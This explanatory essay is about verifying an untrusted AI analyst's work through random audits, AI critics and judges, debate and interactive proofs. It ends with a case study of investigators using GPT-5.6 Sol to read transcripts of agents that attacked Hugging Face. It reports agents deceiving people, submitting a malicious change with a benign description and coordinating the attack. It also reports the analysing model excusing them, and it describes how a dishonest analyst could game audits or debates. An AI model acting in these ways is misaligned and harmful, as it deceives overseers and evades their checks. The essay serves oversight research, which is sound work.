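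Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to catch some shared errors without human labels. The company asks each model, in separate requests, whether a complaint concerns a billing error and whether it does not. A model that answers yes to both must be wrong about one of them, and if both models do this, they share an error. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests of written answers, the method exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted. It can't catch an error when a model answers both questions wrongly, because the answers don't contradict each other.

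### Judges that see the analyst's answer

AI judges, like people, tend to stay close to an answer they have seen. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to score 20 texts out of five, with and without a note that gave a random low score for an earlier attempt. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw the note, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its scores by 0.7 points on average. In a second experiment, with company data that people had labelled, similar notes prevented 48% of error corrections and made 10% of correct judgments wrong. A warning to disregard the note didn't reduce the shift in scores, though it improved accuracy on the company data.

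Other background material can have a similar effect. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), judges relied on a record they were given and missed faults in the texts that the record didn't cover. After a warning that the record was incomplete, three of the four judges caught most of these faults again, but they also raised false alarms about as often as they had without any record.

The simplest remedy is to have the second model label each complaint before it sees anything from the analyst. If the company needs a judge that sees the label, it can use a procedure that fixes the evidence first. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found that judges shifted less towards the labels they saw under such a procedure.

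### What critics add

A critic has to name each fault, which gives people something specific to check. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked people to find flaws in summaries, some of which contained a flaw the writer had planted to mislead. People found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with a list of AI criticisms. The writers judged a similar share of people's criticisms valid with the AI's help (71%) and without it (73%), so more than a quarter were invalid either way.

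OpenAI later trained a critic called CriticGPT, mostly on computer code in which people had planted bugs. In McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues' *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), it caught more planted bugs than experienced reviewers paid by OpenAI. It also reported invented and trivial bugs, at a rate that McAleese and colleagues call "still quite high". People working with the critic reported these less often than the critic alone, but more often than people working without it.

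The critic also checked answers that a reviewer had rated flawless. Where it reported a problem, people who read its criticism agreed in 24% of cases that the answer was substantially worse than its rating. Without the critic, a second reviewer marked down only 6% of such answers. This comparison favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers where it reported a problem.

False alarm rates vary widely in newer tests. In *RPCBench* (2026), 11 models wrongly criticised 0.55% of sound requests for recommendations, but they missed about half of the flawed ones. In *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026), one model called correct database queries defective 47% of the time and some never did, though the test had only 15 correct queries. Some apparent false alarms are real faults that nobody had listed. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) examined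 100 criticisms of scientific papers that matched nothing in the answer key, and found that 67 were valid concerns and 13 were factually wrong.

*Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (Dunivin, Noori and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to the company's problem. GPT-4o labelled 3,149 emails about software projects in six categories. It had done well on a test set, but when a researcher read 60 of its "yes" labels in each category, between 8% and 53% were wrong, depending on the category. The same model then reviewed every "yes" in the four worst categories, using a description of the two kinds of mistake the researcher had found. This review caught between 58% and 84% of the wrong labels, and between 79% and 100% of its rejections were right. F1 scores rose by 0.18 and 0.25 in the two weakest categories and by about 0.05 in the others. These results may somewhat overstate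 the benefit, because the researchers used the same 60 labels per category to write the review instructions and to test the review.

In one category, the critic caught 75% of the wrong labels and rejected about 6% of the right ones. If it did as well on the company's 24,000 flagged complaints, it would remove 6,000 of the 8,000 false flags and about 1,000 of the 16,000 genuine ones. Precision would rise from 67% to 88%, while recall would fall from 89% to 83%. To find complaints that the analyst missed, the company would need to run the critic on the unflagged complaints too.

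### Measuring the checker

A checker's approval means little until the company knows how often the checker approves wrong labels. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models check AI feedback on students' programs. About 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. Most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback, but they typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. At those rates, a checker would approve about 944 of 1,000 pieces of feedback, and 6% of the approved pieces would be invalid, only slightly less than the 7.5% without a check.

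Voting helped only a little. A majority vote caught 19% of the invalid feedback, and rejecting feedback when at least four models objected caught 31%. Jain and colleagues got their most accurate estimates by using human labels to work out each checker's error rates and correct for them.

The company can do this with the 500 complaints that people have already labelled. The analyst mislabelled 25 of them. Suppose the checker flags 15 of those 25 wrong labels and 19 of the 475 correct ones. It catches 60% of the errors, with an interval of roughly 39% to 79%, and wrongly flags 4% of the correct labels. Over the whole corpus, that means about 6,000 errors caught and 7,600 false alarms. If the company reversed every label the checker flagged, the number of wrong labels would rise from 10,000 to 11,600. The checker would still be useful for choosing which complaints people read.

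Those human labels must come from this corpus, because a checker that does well on legal questions or computer code may not recognise a disputed refund. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring each pairing of model and judge separately, so the company should repeat the test when it replaces the analyst or the checker.

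## Methods meant to hold when the analyst may be dishonest

An honest analyst makes mistakes where the complaints are hard to read, but a dishonest one can carefully label the complaints people are likely to check and mislabel the rest on purpose. A good score on the checked complaints is then little evidence about the rest, unless the analyst could not have known which ones people would check.

An AI might be dishonest because someone tampered with its instructions, or because its training left it with aims that differ from the company's. The investigators Sloan describes could not rule out that the AIs reading their agent logs were deceiving them. Proving that an AI is honest is very hard, so it makes more sense to limit what a dishonest one could get away with.

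### Commitment before the draw

The simplest defence is to make the analyst finish before anyone chooses what to check. The analyst hands over all 200,000 labels, and the company stores a copy that the analyst can't change. After that, a program draws a random sample, using a starting number the analyst could not have predicted, such as the result of a dice roll. People read the sampled complaints in the company's own files, because an analyst that supplied the text could alter it.

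The checkers draw the sample after the analyst has submitted all 200,000 labels, because an analyst that knew which 500 complaints were in the sample could label those correctly and the other 199,500 however it liked.

To move the share of billing complaints from 9% to 12%, the analyst needs at least 6,000 false labels, or 3% of the corpus. Each random check has a 97% chance of missing them, so the chance that 100 checks all miss is 0.97^100, or about 5%. The company therefore catches at least one false label 95% of the time. Smaller lies are harder to catch:

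| False labels | Most they can move the share | Chance that 100 checks catch one | Chance that 500 checks catch one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 3 points | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 1 point | 63% | 99% |
| 200 | 0.1 points | 10% | 39% |
| 20 | 0.01 points | 1% | 5% |

A random audit is good at catching wrong totals but will usually miss rare complaints that the analyst has hidden. To find hidden complaints about deaths, the company still needs its word search and its list of closed accounts, which don't depend on the analyst. Planted complaints help only if the analyst can't recognise them, since otherwise it can flag the planted ones and still hide the real ones.

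Finding a false label doesn't prove that the analyst lied. The analyst in the example mislabels 5% of complaints, so 100 checks would turn up about five errors even if it were honest. But the company doesn't need to tell lies from mistakes to fix the total. If the analyst committed to its labels before the draw, the correction that turned 12% into 9% gives an equally reliable figure and interval either way.

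### Checking a summary piece by piece

A written summary has no list of labels to sample, but people can still check it if the AI builds it in small steps and saves each step.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with whole books, mostly novels, in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). Software cut each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens. A version of GPT-3 summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and repeated this until a single summary covered the book, which usually took four levels. At each level, the model also saw its summaries of earlier parts of the book for context.

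People trained the model by writing summaries, or choosing the better of two, at single points in this tree. They judged each summary only against the text it summarised, which was a passage from the book at the bottom level and a set of summaries higher up. Reading and summarising a whole book took a person more than 13 hours, over 50 times as long as one of these tasks.

Wu and colleagues ran the final test on 40 popular books from 2020 that the model had not seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote a summary and rated the model's summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but on average its summaries were much worse than the ones people wrote. A current model would surely do better than GPT-3, which is very old, but errors would pass up the tree in the same way.

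If each level keeps a detail with probability 0.9, the chance that the detail survives four levels is 0.9^4, or about 0.66. Ratings for whole books were lower than ratings for any of the separate tasks, which Wu and colleagues attributed to accumulated errors. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* did not mention the presidency.

Some errors start in the lowest-level summaries because a passage lacks context. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand in a dance, and the model summarised this as a request for "her hand in marriage". A person who compared that summary with the passage alone could easily have approved it. Wu and colleagues also worried about themes made up of many small details, each too minor for a chapter summary. The company's 300 complaints about overheating batteries could be lost this way if the AI summarised the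 corpus in 200 batches of 1,000, because each batch would contain only one or two of them.

A dishonest analyst can easily exploit this, because people who check the upper levels compare summaries with other summaries and will approve a faithful summary of a false one. But the saved steps let a reader trace any doubtful statement in the final report back to the original text. An omission leaves no statement to trace, so to find one the reader has to start from random passages in the original text.

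### Debate

A total includes every part of the data, whereas a summary can leave parts out, so if two AIs disagree about a total, they must also disagree about at least one of its parts. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses this idea to let a person settle disputes about material too large to read.

In a debate, two AIs each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person picks one winner, the AI that gave the most true and useful information. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

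Suppose the analyst counts 24,000 billing complaints in a file of 200,000 complaints, and a second AI, the challenger, counts 18,000. The analyst has to split its count between the two halves of the file, say 13,000 in the first half and 11,000 in the second. The challenger picks a half where its own count differs, perhaps the first, where it counts only 8,500. The analyst then splits its count for that half in the same way. Each step halves the number of complaints in dispute, so after about 18 steps only one is left, which the analyst counted as a billing complaint and the challenger didn't. A manager reads that complaint and checks that the analyst's two counts add up at each step, which takes about 18 additions.

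If the total is false, the count for at least one part must also be false, so a lying analyst can't escape by choosing a clever split. A lying challenger also fails, because if the analyst's count is right in every part, checking the last disputed part will confirm it.

Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers below some large number. They also apply the method to long computations, where the two sides narrow their dispute to a single step. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing they require, gives a rough measure of the method's reach. A judge who can only check a finished answer can settle problems in the class NP. With perfect debaters, the same judge could settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is much larger. The original design assumed that the honest side could carry out an exponential number of steps,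 which is impractical for large problems. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions in which the honest side needs far fewer steps, even against a dishonest side that can take exponentially many.

The halving game is too strict for real labels because it tests whether a total is exactly right. An honest analyst with 10,000 wrong labels could lose to any challenger that found a part where the count was off by one. The game is also unnecessary if both AIs have committed to a label for every complaint, since people can then go straight to the labels that differ. It is more useful when nobody has stored the parts, as with a long calculation.

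Requiring a liar to commit to an answer also makes lying harder in debates. Irving and colleagues had two programs argue about which digit a handwritten image showed. The judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels, which the players took turns revealing. When the six pixels were chosen at random instead, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. The honest player won 88.9% of debates when the liar had to name its false digit at the start, but only 74.4% when the liar could win with any wrong digit the judge picked.

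Neither player could fake a pixel, and Irving and colleagues stress that debate works only if the players can't fake the evidence they show the judge. The company's program for checking quotations can enforce this.

### Experiments with judges who could not read the text

Most of the evidence about debate comes from QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts. The experiments mainly used science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The debaters have read the story but the judge has not, so the judge is in roughly the same position as the managers, who have not read the data their AI analyzed.

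The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 194 people had 90 seconds with each story, too little time to read it. They did better when they also saw short extracts that writers had picked to support the right answer and a wrong one. Adding the writers' arguments for each answer did not help further. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), the writers also rebutted each other's arguments, and 16 selected judges had up to five minutes for each decision. The judges were right about 75% of the time with extracts alone and 72% when arguments and rebuttals were added, a difference that could be due to chance.

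In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the whole story from the judge, who could ask questions for any number of rounds. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, could show the judge short quotations that software had verified. Michael and colleagues compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single adviser who has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. On average, the debates revealed only 3.5% of the story.

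Dishonest advisers fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies where the judge was wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the adviser. In 46% of the debates where the judge was wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. When GPT-4 played the debaters and advisers, debate had no advantage over consultancy, partly because GPT-4 quoted little of the story and lied badly. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 was a dishonest adviser, but only 74% of the time when it was an honest one.

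Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* when they used a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, and chose the most persuasive of several drafts for each argument.

| Experiment | Who argued | Who judged | Debate | One adviser | No help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | Not tested |
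| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | Not tested |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | AI | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment could also tell fairly well when they were right. When the researchers kept only the judgments that people made with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and accuracy on those was 94%. AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as single advisers became more persuasive.

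*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person who questions one model and then decides whether to accept its answer is in a consultancy. Managers who ask the analyst to defend its report are in this position, and a more persuasive analyst may only be better at misleading them. It would be safer to add a second AI that is rewarded for refuting the first.

Debate still works less well than reading the source. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared the methods on nine tasks with AI judges. When the researchers hid the source article, debate beat both consultancy and guessing for all but the weakest judge, but every judge did best when it read the article itself. On tasks such as mathematics, where the debaters had no hidden text to draw on, debate gave little or no advantage over letting the judge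 answer alone. If a disputed complaint takes a minute to read, the manager should read it before listening to arguments about it.

Kenton and colleagues also let the AI choose which side to argue, which is closer to what an analyst does. A single adviser convinced the judge about as often when its choice was wrong as when it was right. In debates, the judge was much better at noticing a wrong choice, though slightly more likely to reject a right one.

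Training debaters helps somewhat. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), models practised against copies of themselves. On the harder questions, an AI judge was right 65.7% of the time after debates, compared with 56.7% after consultancies with one adviser. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) puts the gain from the training itself at about 4%. Even after debates, the judge was wrong on about a third of the harder questions, so this method does not offer much protection against an analyst determined to deceive.

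Newer experiments have mostly moved away from hidden texts. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 507 people about little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. People's accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate but barely changed after a consultancy, going from 51% to 49%. A weighted vote among several people did better still, rising from 46% to 65%.

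AI judges gained much less from debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which models trained through debate got better at mathematics but learned to exploit their AI judge's weaknesses. On this evidence, the company should have people judge any important dispute.

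Checking an analysis will get harder as AI analysts get stronger. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate, but all four did worse as the supervised AI got stronger.

None of these experiments involved counting across a large collection. A story of 7,000 tokens is less than 1/5,000 the size of the company's corpus. One good quotation can be enough to settle many questions about a story, but it isn't enough to establish a percentage.

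### Where debate can fail

Two AIs won't argue about a mistake they both make, and the previous section gave reasons to expect their mistakes to overlap a good deal. They could also agree to lie. A random audit covers both cases because it checks complaints even when the AIs agree about them.

Definitions are another weak point. The two people who labelled the sample of 500 disagreed on 18 complaints, which suggests about 7,200 such cases in the whole corpus. A dishonest analyst could call all of those billing errors and report 10.8% instead of the true 9%, and it could defend every label. A halving debate would then end on a disputed refund, and the manager's verdict would depend on who argued better about the meaning of "billing error". The company can limit this by settling the codebook first and allowing "unclear" as a verdict.

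A more technical problem is the obfuscated argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes it as an argument that one side splits into many parts, exactly one of them false, so that neither side can tell which. Its example is a debate about whether a large number is prime. Suppose the dishonest side divides all the possible factors into thousands of ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. The honest side can quickly test whether the number is prime, and when the test shows it isn't, the honest side knows that at least one claim is false. But finding the factor may be far beyond either side's computing power, in which case the honest side can't name a false claim, which it must do to win.

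If the analyst bases its claim about the app on 200 small inferences about customers, price plans and dates, the challenger might have good evidence that the claim is wrong but be unable to say which inference fails. Counts of complaints don't have this problem, since the challenger can check any part of a count by reading the complaints in it.

In prover-estimator debate, the challenger estimates how likely each inference is to be true instead of having to find the false one, and the analyst has to show that one of those estimates is wrong. If one of the 200 inferences is false and neither side can tell which, the challenger can give each a 99.5% chance of being true. The analyst can't show that any particular estimate is wrong, but together the estimates imply that about one inference is false, which is enough to reject a conclusion that needs all 200.

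An honest analyst could lose in the same way. Even if all 200 inferences were true, the challenger could give each one a probability of 99.5%, and the analyst might be unable to prove that such a small doubt was wrong. The proof therefore assumes that arguments are stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates wouldn't change the conclusion. An explanation backed by several independent kinds of evidence could meet that condition, but a long chain of inferences that all have to hold would not.

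### Interactive proofs about distributions

Theorists have also asked what a checker can verify from a small random sample and the statements of an AI it doesn't trust. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker checker that a claim is true. A good protocol makes the checker very unlikely to accept a false claim, whatever the prover does. According to *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026), Chiesa and Gur introduced such proofs for claims about a distribution (the probability of drawing each possible item), and Herman and Rothblum developed them further.

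Suppose every complaint carried one of a million possible fault codes, and the company wanted to know roughly how many different codes were in use. This is hard to learn from a sample because rare codes seldom turn up. For N possible codes, a checker working alone needs on the order of N / log N samples, or about 70,000 for a million codes. Herman and Rothblum proved in *Verifying the unseen* (2022) that a checker with an untrusted prover needs only about √N, or 1,000. Both figures leave out constants and some smaller factors, so the real numbers could be considerably larger. The same reduction applies to measuring how evenly the complaints are spread across the codes.

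The checker can test the prover's statements with a small sample by looking for repeats. If a million codes were all equally common, repeats would start to appear only after about 1,000 draws. If the prover claims this but the checker keeps drawing the same few codes, the claim is almost certainly wrong. In the full protocol, the checker also asks the prover how common the sampled codes are and tests whether the answers are consistent.

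The 2022 result covers properties that stay the same if someone renames all the codes. The number of codes in use is one of these, but the share of complaints about billing is not, because it depends on which codes mean "billing". Herman and Rothblum later extended the method to other properties, and *Verification of Statistical Properties* (2026) lists a paper titled *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property*. The company doesn't need a prover to check a single share, because a random sample is enough.

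The theory would be more useful for a question such as how many different problems customers have, but complaints don't satisfy its assumptions. The checker has to know exactly which item it has drawn, as it would with a fault code in a table. Two people may describe the main problem in a complaint differently, so a dishonest analyst could blame any mismatch on interpretation. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* covers a case where the checker can draw inputs and run a function on them to get definite answers. For complaints, that function would be a careful reader's judgment, which takes a minute each time and isn't always the same.

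These proofs are also approximate. The checker accepts any claim close enough to the truth, so a dishonest prover could still hide 20 complaints about deaths.

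## A worked case: six days with 1,300 agent transcripts

The investigation Sloan wrote about used several of these checks under severe time pressure. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices finding out what the agents had done and why, and they describe the work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

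### What there was to read

The investigators ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and written reasoning. Many were millions of tokens long. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the set to 10,000 novels. At eight hours a novel, one person would need about 40 years of full-time work to read it. The three investigators had 18 working days between them.

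GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, therefore did nearly all the reading. The investigators used about $400,000 of model time, roughly $300 per transcript, which OpenAI provided free. By the last visit, OpenAI let them process 400 million tokens a minute, enough to read 10,000 novels in a few minutes. The AI's reports came to well over a thousand pages, more than 55 a day for each investigator, so the slowest step was reading them.

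OpenAI also supplied 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had used. Files, mostly in fragments, made up 87% of the entries. After the investigators pieced the fragments together, they had about 6,000 files and 63,000 messages, so files were about 9% of the reassembled items. Any statement about what the agents mostly posted therefore depends on whether it counts entries or items.

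A simple text filter had selected the 1.2 million entries from a collection of 20 million. With help from an OpenAI researcher, the investigators examined what the filter had excluded, much as lawyers do in an elusion test, and found nothing that looked like deliberate communication. GPT-5.6 Sol picked the random sample for part of this check, though an ordinary program would have been safer.

### Checking that the transcripts were complete

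On their first visit, at the end of July, the investigators received about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. A search like that finds agents that took part in the attack but can miss the work that led up to it. In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how much was missing.

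They measured the gap on their second visit. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, leaving out files, and had an AI look for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the AI found the writers of only three. OpenAI later searched more closely and found six. In a larger test, it drew 2,000 random messages, kept about 300 that clearly concerned the attack, and traced 25% of those.

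Only six of the 15 attack messages could be traced, which was enough to show that a lot was missing from the transcripts. If the transcripts had covered 90% of the attack messages, the chance of tracing six or fewer would have been about 3 in a million. But the sample was too small to show how much was missing, because the interval for six out of 15 runs from 16% to 68%. The rise from three to six also shows that the first search missed messages that were in the transcripts, which made the set look less complete than it was.

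OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. It had selected them with a simple search for agents that had used the message board, whether or not they had joined the attack. On their third visit, in mid-August, the investigators drew another 100 random messages. For 93 of them, an AI found the exact action that produced the message. For six more, it found only the agent.

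| Transcripts | Messages tested | Traced | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 285, investigators' search | 15 about the attack | 3 | 20% | 4–48% |
| First 285, OpenAI's closer search | The same 15 | 6 | 40% | 16–68% |
| First 285, OpenAI's larger sample | About 300 about the attack | About 75 | 25% | 20–30% |
| Final 1,300, traced to an action | 100 of any kind | 93 | 93% | 86–97% |
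| Final 1,300, traced to an agent | The same 100 | 99 | 99% | 94.6–99.97% |

The lower end of the last interval is the share p at which a random 100 would include 99 or more traceable messages only 2.5% of the time:

p^100 + 100 × p^99 × (1 − p) = 0.025

The solution, which is the lower end of the interval, is about 94.6%. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in the final set accounted for "well over 95%" of the relevant activity on the board. The best estimate, 99%, fits that description, but the sample alone doesn't quite rule out a figure just below 95%. If they had traced 297 of 300 messages, the interval would have started at 97.1%.

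The result also depends on the AI that did the tracing. Its instructions were to search exhaustively and, if that failed, to try again with creative methods. That should reduce missed matches but could produce false ones. Of the 99 matches, 93 are easy to check, because a program can test whether each message's text appears in the action the AI named. The other six rest partly on clues such as an agent's name. If three of those six were wrong, the total would be 96 out of 100 and the interval would start at 90%. The report's breakdown of the 100 messages adds up to 101, perhaps because a message sent by a background script appears in two rows.

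Even a traced agent's transcript may be incomplete. Some transcripts stop early, and others have gaps where the agent's computing environment restarted. Wijk and colleagues therefore estimated that the transcripts captured only a bit over 90% of board activity. A separate calculation suggested that 3–4% of the agents' activity was missing because of restarts. It had first given 7.5%, which the investigators considered too high. OpenAI removed their reasons from the published report, so readers can't check the adjustment.

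Sampling messages also provides little information about agents that read the board but seldom wrote on it. The messages came from a copy of the board OpenAI made on July 20, so the test could not detect anything missing from that copy.

The fuller set of transcripts changed the investigators' account of the incident. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra says that before the third visit, the investigators had seen agents assign each other work but could not tell whether this was real coordination or "some sort of weird play-acting". Once they had most of the transcripts, they could follow a project from the agent that proposed it to the agents that worked on it. They also learned that a word they had taken for a stage of a project was an agent's name. Greenblatt writes that until almost the end, they were missing parts of the story they now consider key.

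### Twelve sweeps through every transcript

The investigators defined twelve kinds of behaviour, including joining the attack, helping other agents for no clear benefit, deceiving people, and trying to alert a human. They had GPT-5.6 Sol search all the transcripts for each kind, piece by piece. For each piece, the model listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another AI then read the top-rated entries and a random selection of the others, looked up some of the surrounding text, and wrote a report.

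One sweep indicated that roughly 700 agents had joined the attack. The usual way to check such a count is to have people label a random sample, but a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read a transcript of a million tokens. People could label short random passages instead, although the investigators found passages hard to understand without a lot of context.

Another sweep found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of the agents did so. This is close to a claim of absence, so it depends on how many cases the sweep missed. The investigators could have estimated that number by planting passages in which an agent thinks about reporting the attack. They warned that their sweeps for deception could have missed stronger examples, especially if there were few.

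A sweep's results also depend on how people define the behaviour. The first sweep for deception missed one important kind, which the investigators discovered only when they followed up the sweep's results. They then wrote a separate sweep for that kind, but it also missed several cases, so they treated its count as a minimum. Sloan points out that a model asked to read documents answers the questions it was given, while a person who reads them also thinks of new questions. The investigators tried to get some of that benefit by asking an AI to look for anything interesting. Many of its claims did not hold up, but it found some real conflicts between agents.

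The investigators did not have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of the twelve sweeps. Running more sweeps would have made this worse. A company with the same problem should decide how many pages its staff can check before deciding how many questions to ask.

### Working out when things happened

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for the actions in between, so the investigators could not tell which agent had an idea first. They looked for moments when an agent saw the real time, for example because it had asked its computer for the date. A program then estimated the times between those moments, assuming that every entry took equally long. If an agent saw 14:00 at entry 100 and 14:30 at entry 160, the program would date entry 120 to 14:10.

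To test this, the investigators hid one known time, estimated it from the others and compared the estimate with the true time. They did this about 139,000 times. The median error was 12 seconds, 90% of the errors were within about a minute, 99.8% were within five minutes, and the largest was about nine hours.

Those figures make the method look better than it is. Known times tend to cluster, so a hidden time usually had another known time close by, which made it easy to estimate. The test included only cases with a known time on each side, so it did not properly cover the beginnings and ends of transcripts or long stretches without a known time, and adding another 139,000 cases of the same kind would not have fixed that.

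The investigators therefore asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions. The ten times they thought they knew were right to within a few seconds, and the ten they had estimated were right to within a few minutes. This is a more direct test, but it covers only ten estimates. Even if about a quarter of all such estimates were badly wrong, ten random ones would all be good about 5% of the time. Wijk and colleagues expect some of their times to be off by hours. One action seemed to have happened before the message board existed, and they concluded that the time, the order of the transcript or the AI's label was probably wrong.

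### Errors the investigators caught

Some of the AI's errors were simple but went unnoticed for a while. It left a large amount of data out of an early draft of a figure, and it reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Both kinds of error are easier to catch if a program counts the records that go into each figure and recomputes each comparison from the original files.

A subtler problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol often sided with the agent whose transcript it was reading. One agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and given it a harmless description, but the AI's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second AI review the case, its review suggested that the first may have overstated how serious the behaviour was, partly because the agent had "approval from the board". This was the message board, so the approval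 came from other agents. Albergotti compares this to excusing a bank robber because the other robbers had agreed to the robbery.

A program that checks quotations would not catch this kind of error, because every fact in such a summary can be accurate. The error also affects the whole account, because the investigators relied on the AI to choose which episodes they read. They worried that its choices made the agents seem better intentioned, or more impressive and better coordinated, than they were. They also read some randomly chosen passages, which are a better guide to what was typical.

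The AI also had trouble sorting the messages by project. It listed 56 narrow categories, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, assigned the messages to them. The investigators then grouped the narrow categories into broader ones. They found that the model often confused two of the broader categories, both kinds of cheating, so they merged them. Merging two categories removes the errors between them but not the errors between them and the rest. If the company's AI could not tell a wrong bill from a disputed refund, a combined total might still be accurate, but the company would no longer know how many bills were wrong.

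The messages in this exercise came from the transcripts, which yielded about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages, while the board's own records contained just over 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and colleagues think the larger number includes duplicates and messages that agents tried but failed to post, but they still consider the collection fairly representative. It may accurately reflect each project's share of the messages, but agents on some projects may have failed to post more often than others, which would skew those shares.

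Greenblatt writes that the investigators checked the most important claims by hand and asked the AIs to present their evidence clearly enough for people to follow. Wijk and colleagues still expect that other errors remain. They can't estimate how many from the errors they caught, because they had no second, independent search to compare with the first, as capture-recapture requires.

### When the analyst was also a participant

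An obvious objection is that about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol itself, and nearly all the others ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model. The investigators were therefore asking a model to report misconduct by copies of itself and by another model from the same company.

Wijk and colleagues noticed no case in which the model lied to them, but they aren't confident they would have detected one. They also suggest that reading transcripts of agents working together could have made the model more likely to side with those agents. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Cotra calls the method "completely not robust" to a model that was trying to hide the most worrying material, although the investigators don't believe this happened. The favourable summaries don't settle whether the model was trying to mislead, since a model could write them without meaning to.

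Some results depend less on the model's honesty than others. To claim that it had traced a message, the model had to name an action that people could look up. A program calculated the times, and OpenAI's 20 true times came from outside the analysis. The sweeps had no such safeguard, because people could not tell from the results whether the model had left out an entry.

Having people audit random passages would have given some protection. If they had read 200 and found that the sweeps had missed nothing, they could have been 95% confident that the sweeps had missed something in no more than about 1.5% of all passages. The investigators could also have repeated the most important sweeps with another company's model, which would have had less reason to protect OpenAI's agents.

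Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the AI's errors and written clearer reports. But they say a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the six days they had. Albergotti's conclusion that using AI to check AI "came up short" seems too sweeping, because the AI found the events and people could then look them up, even when it judged them poorly.

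Greenblatt thinks the investigators mapped the overall story and got a fairly good picture of the agents' reasoning on some important questions. He expects later incidents to be harder to investigate. These agents wrote out their reasoning in ordinary language, which future models may not do, and the investigators had no strong reason to think the AIs helping them would sabotage the work.
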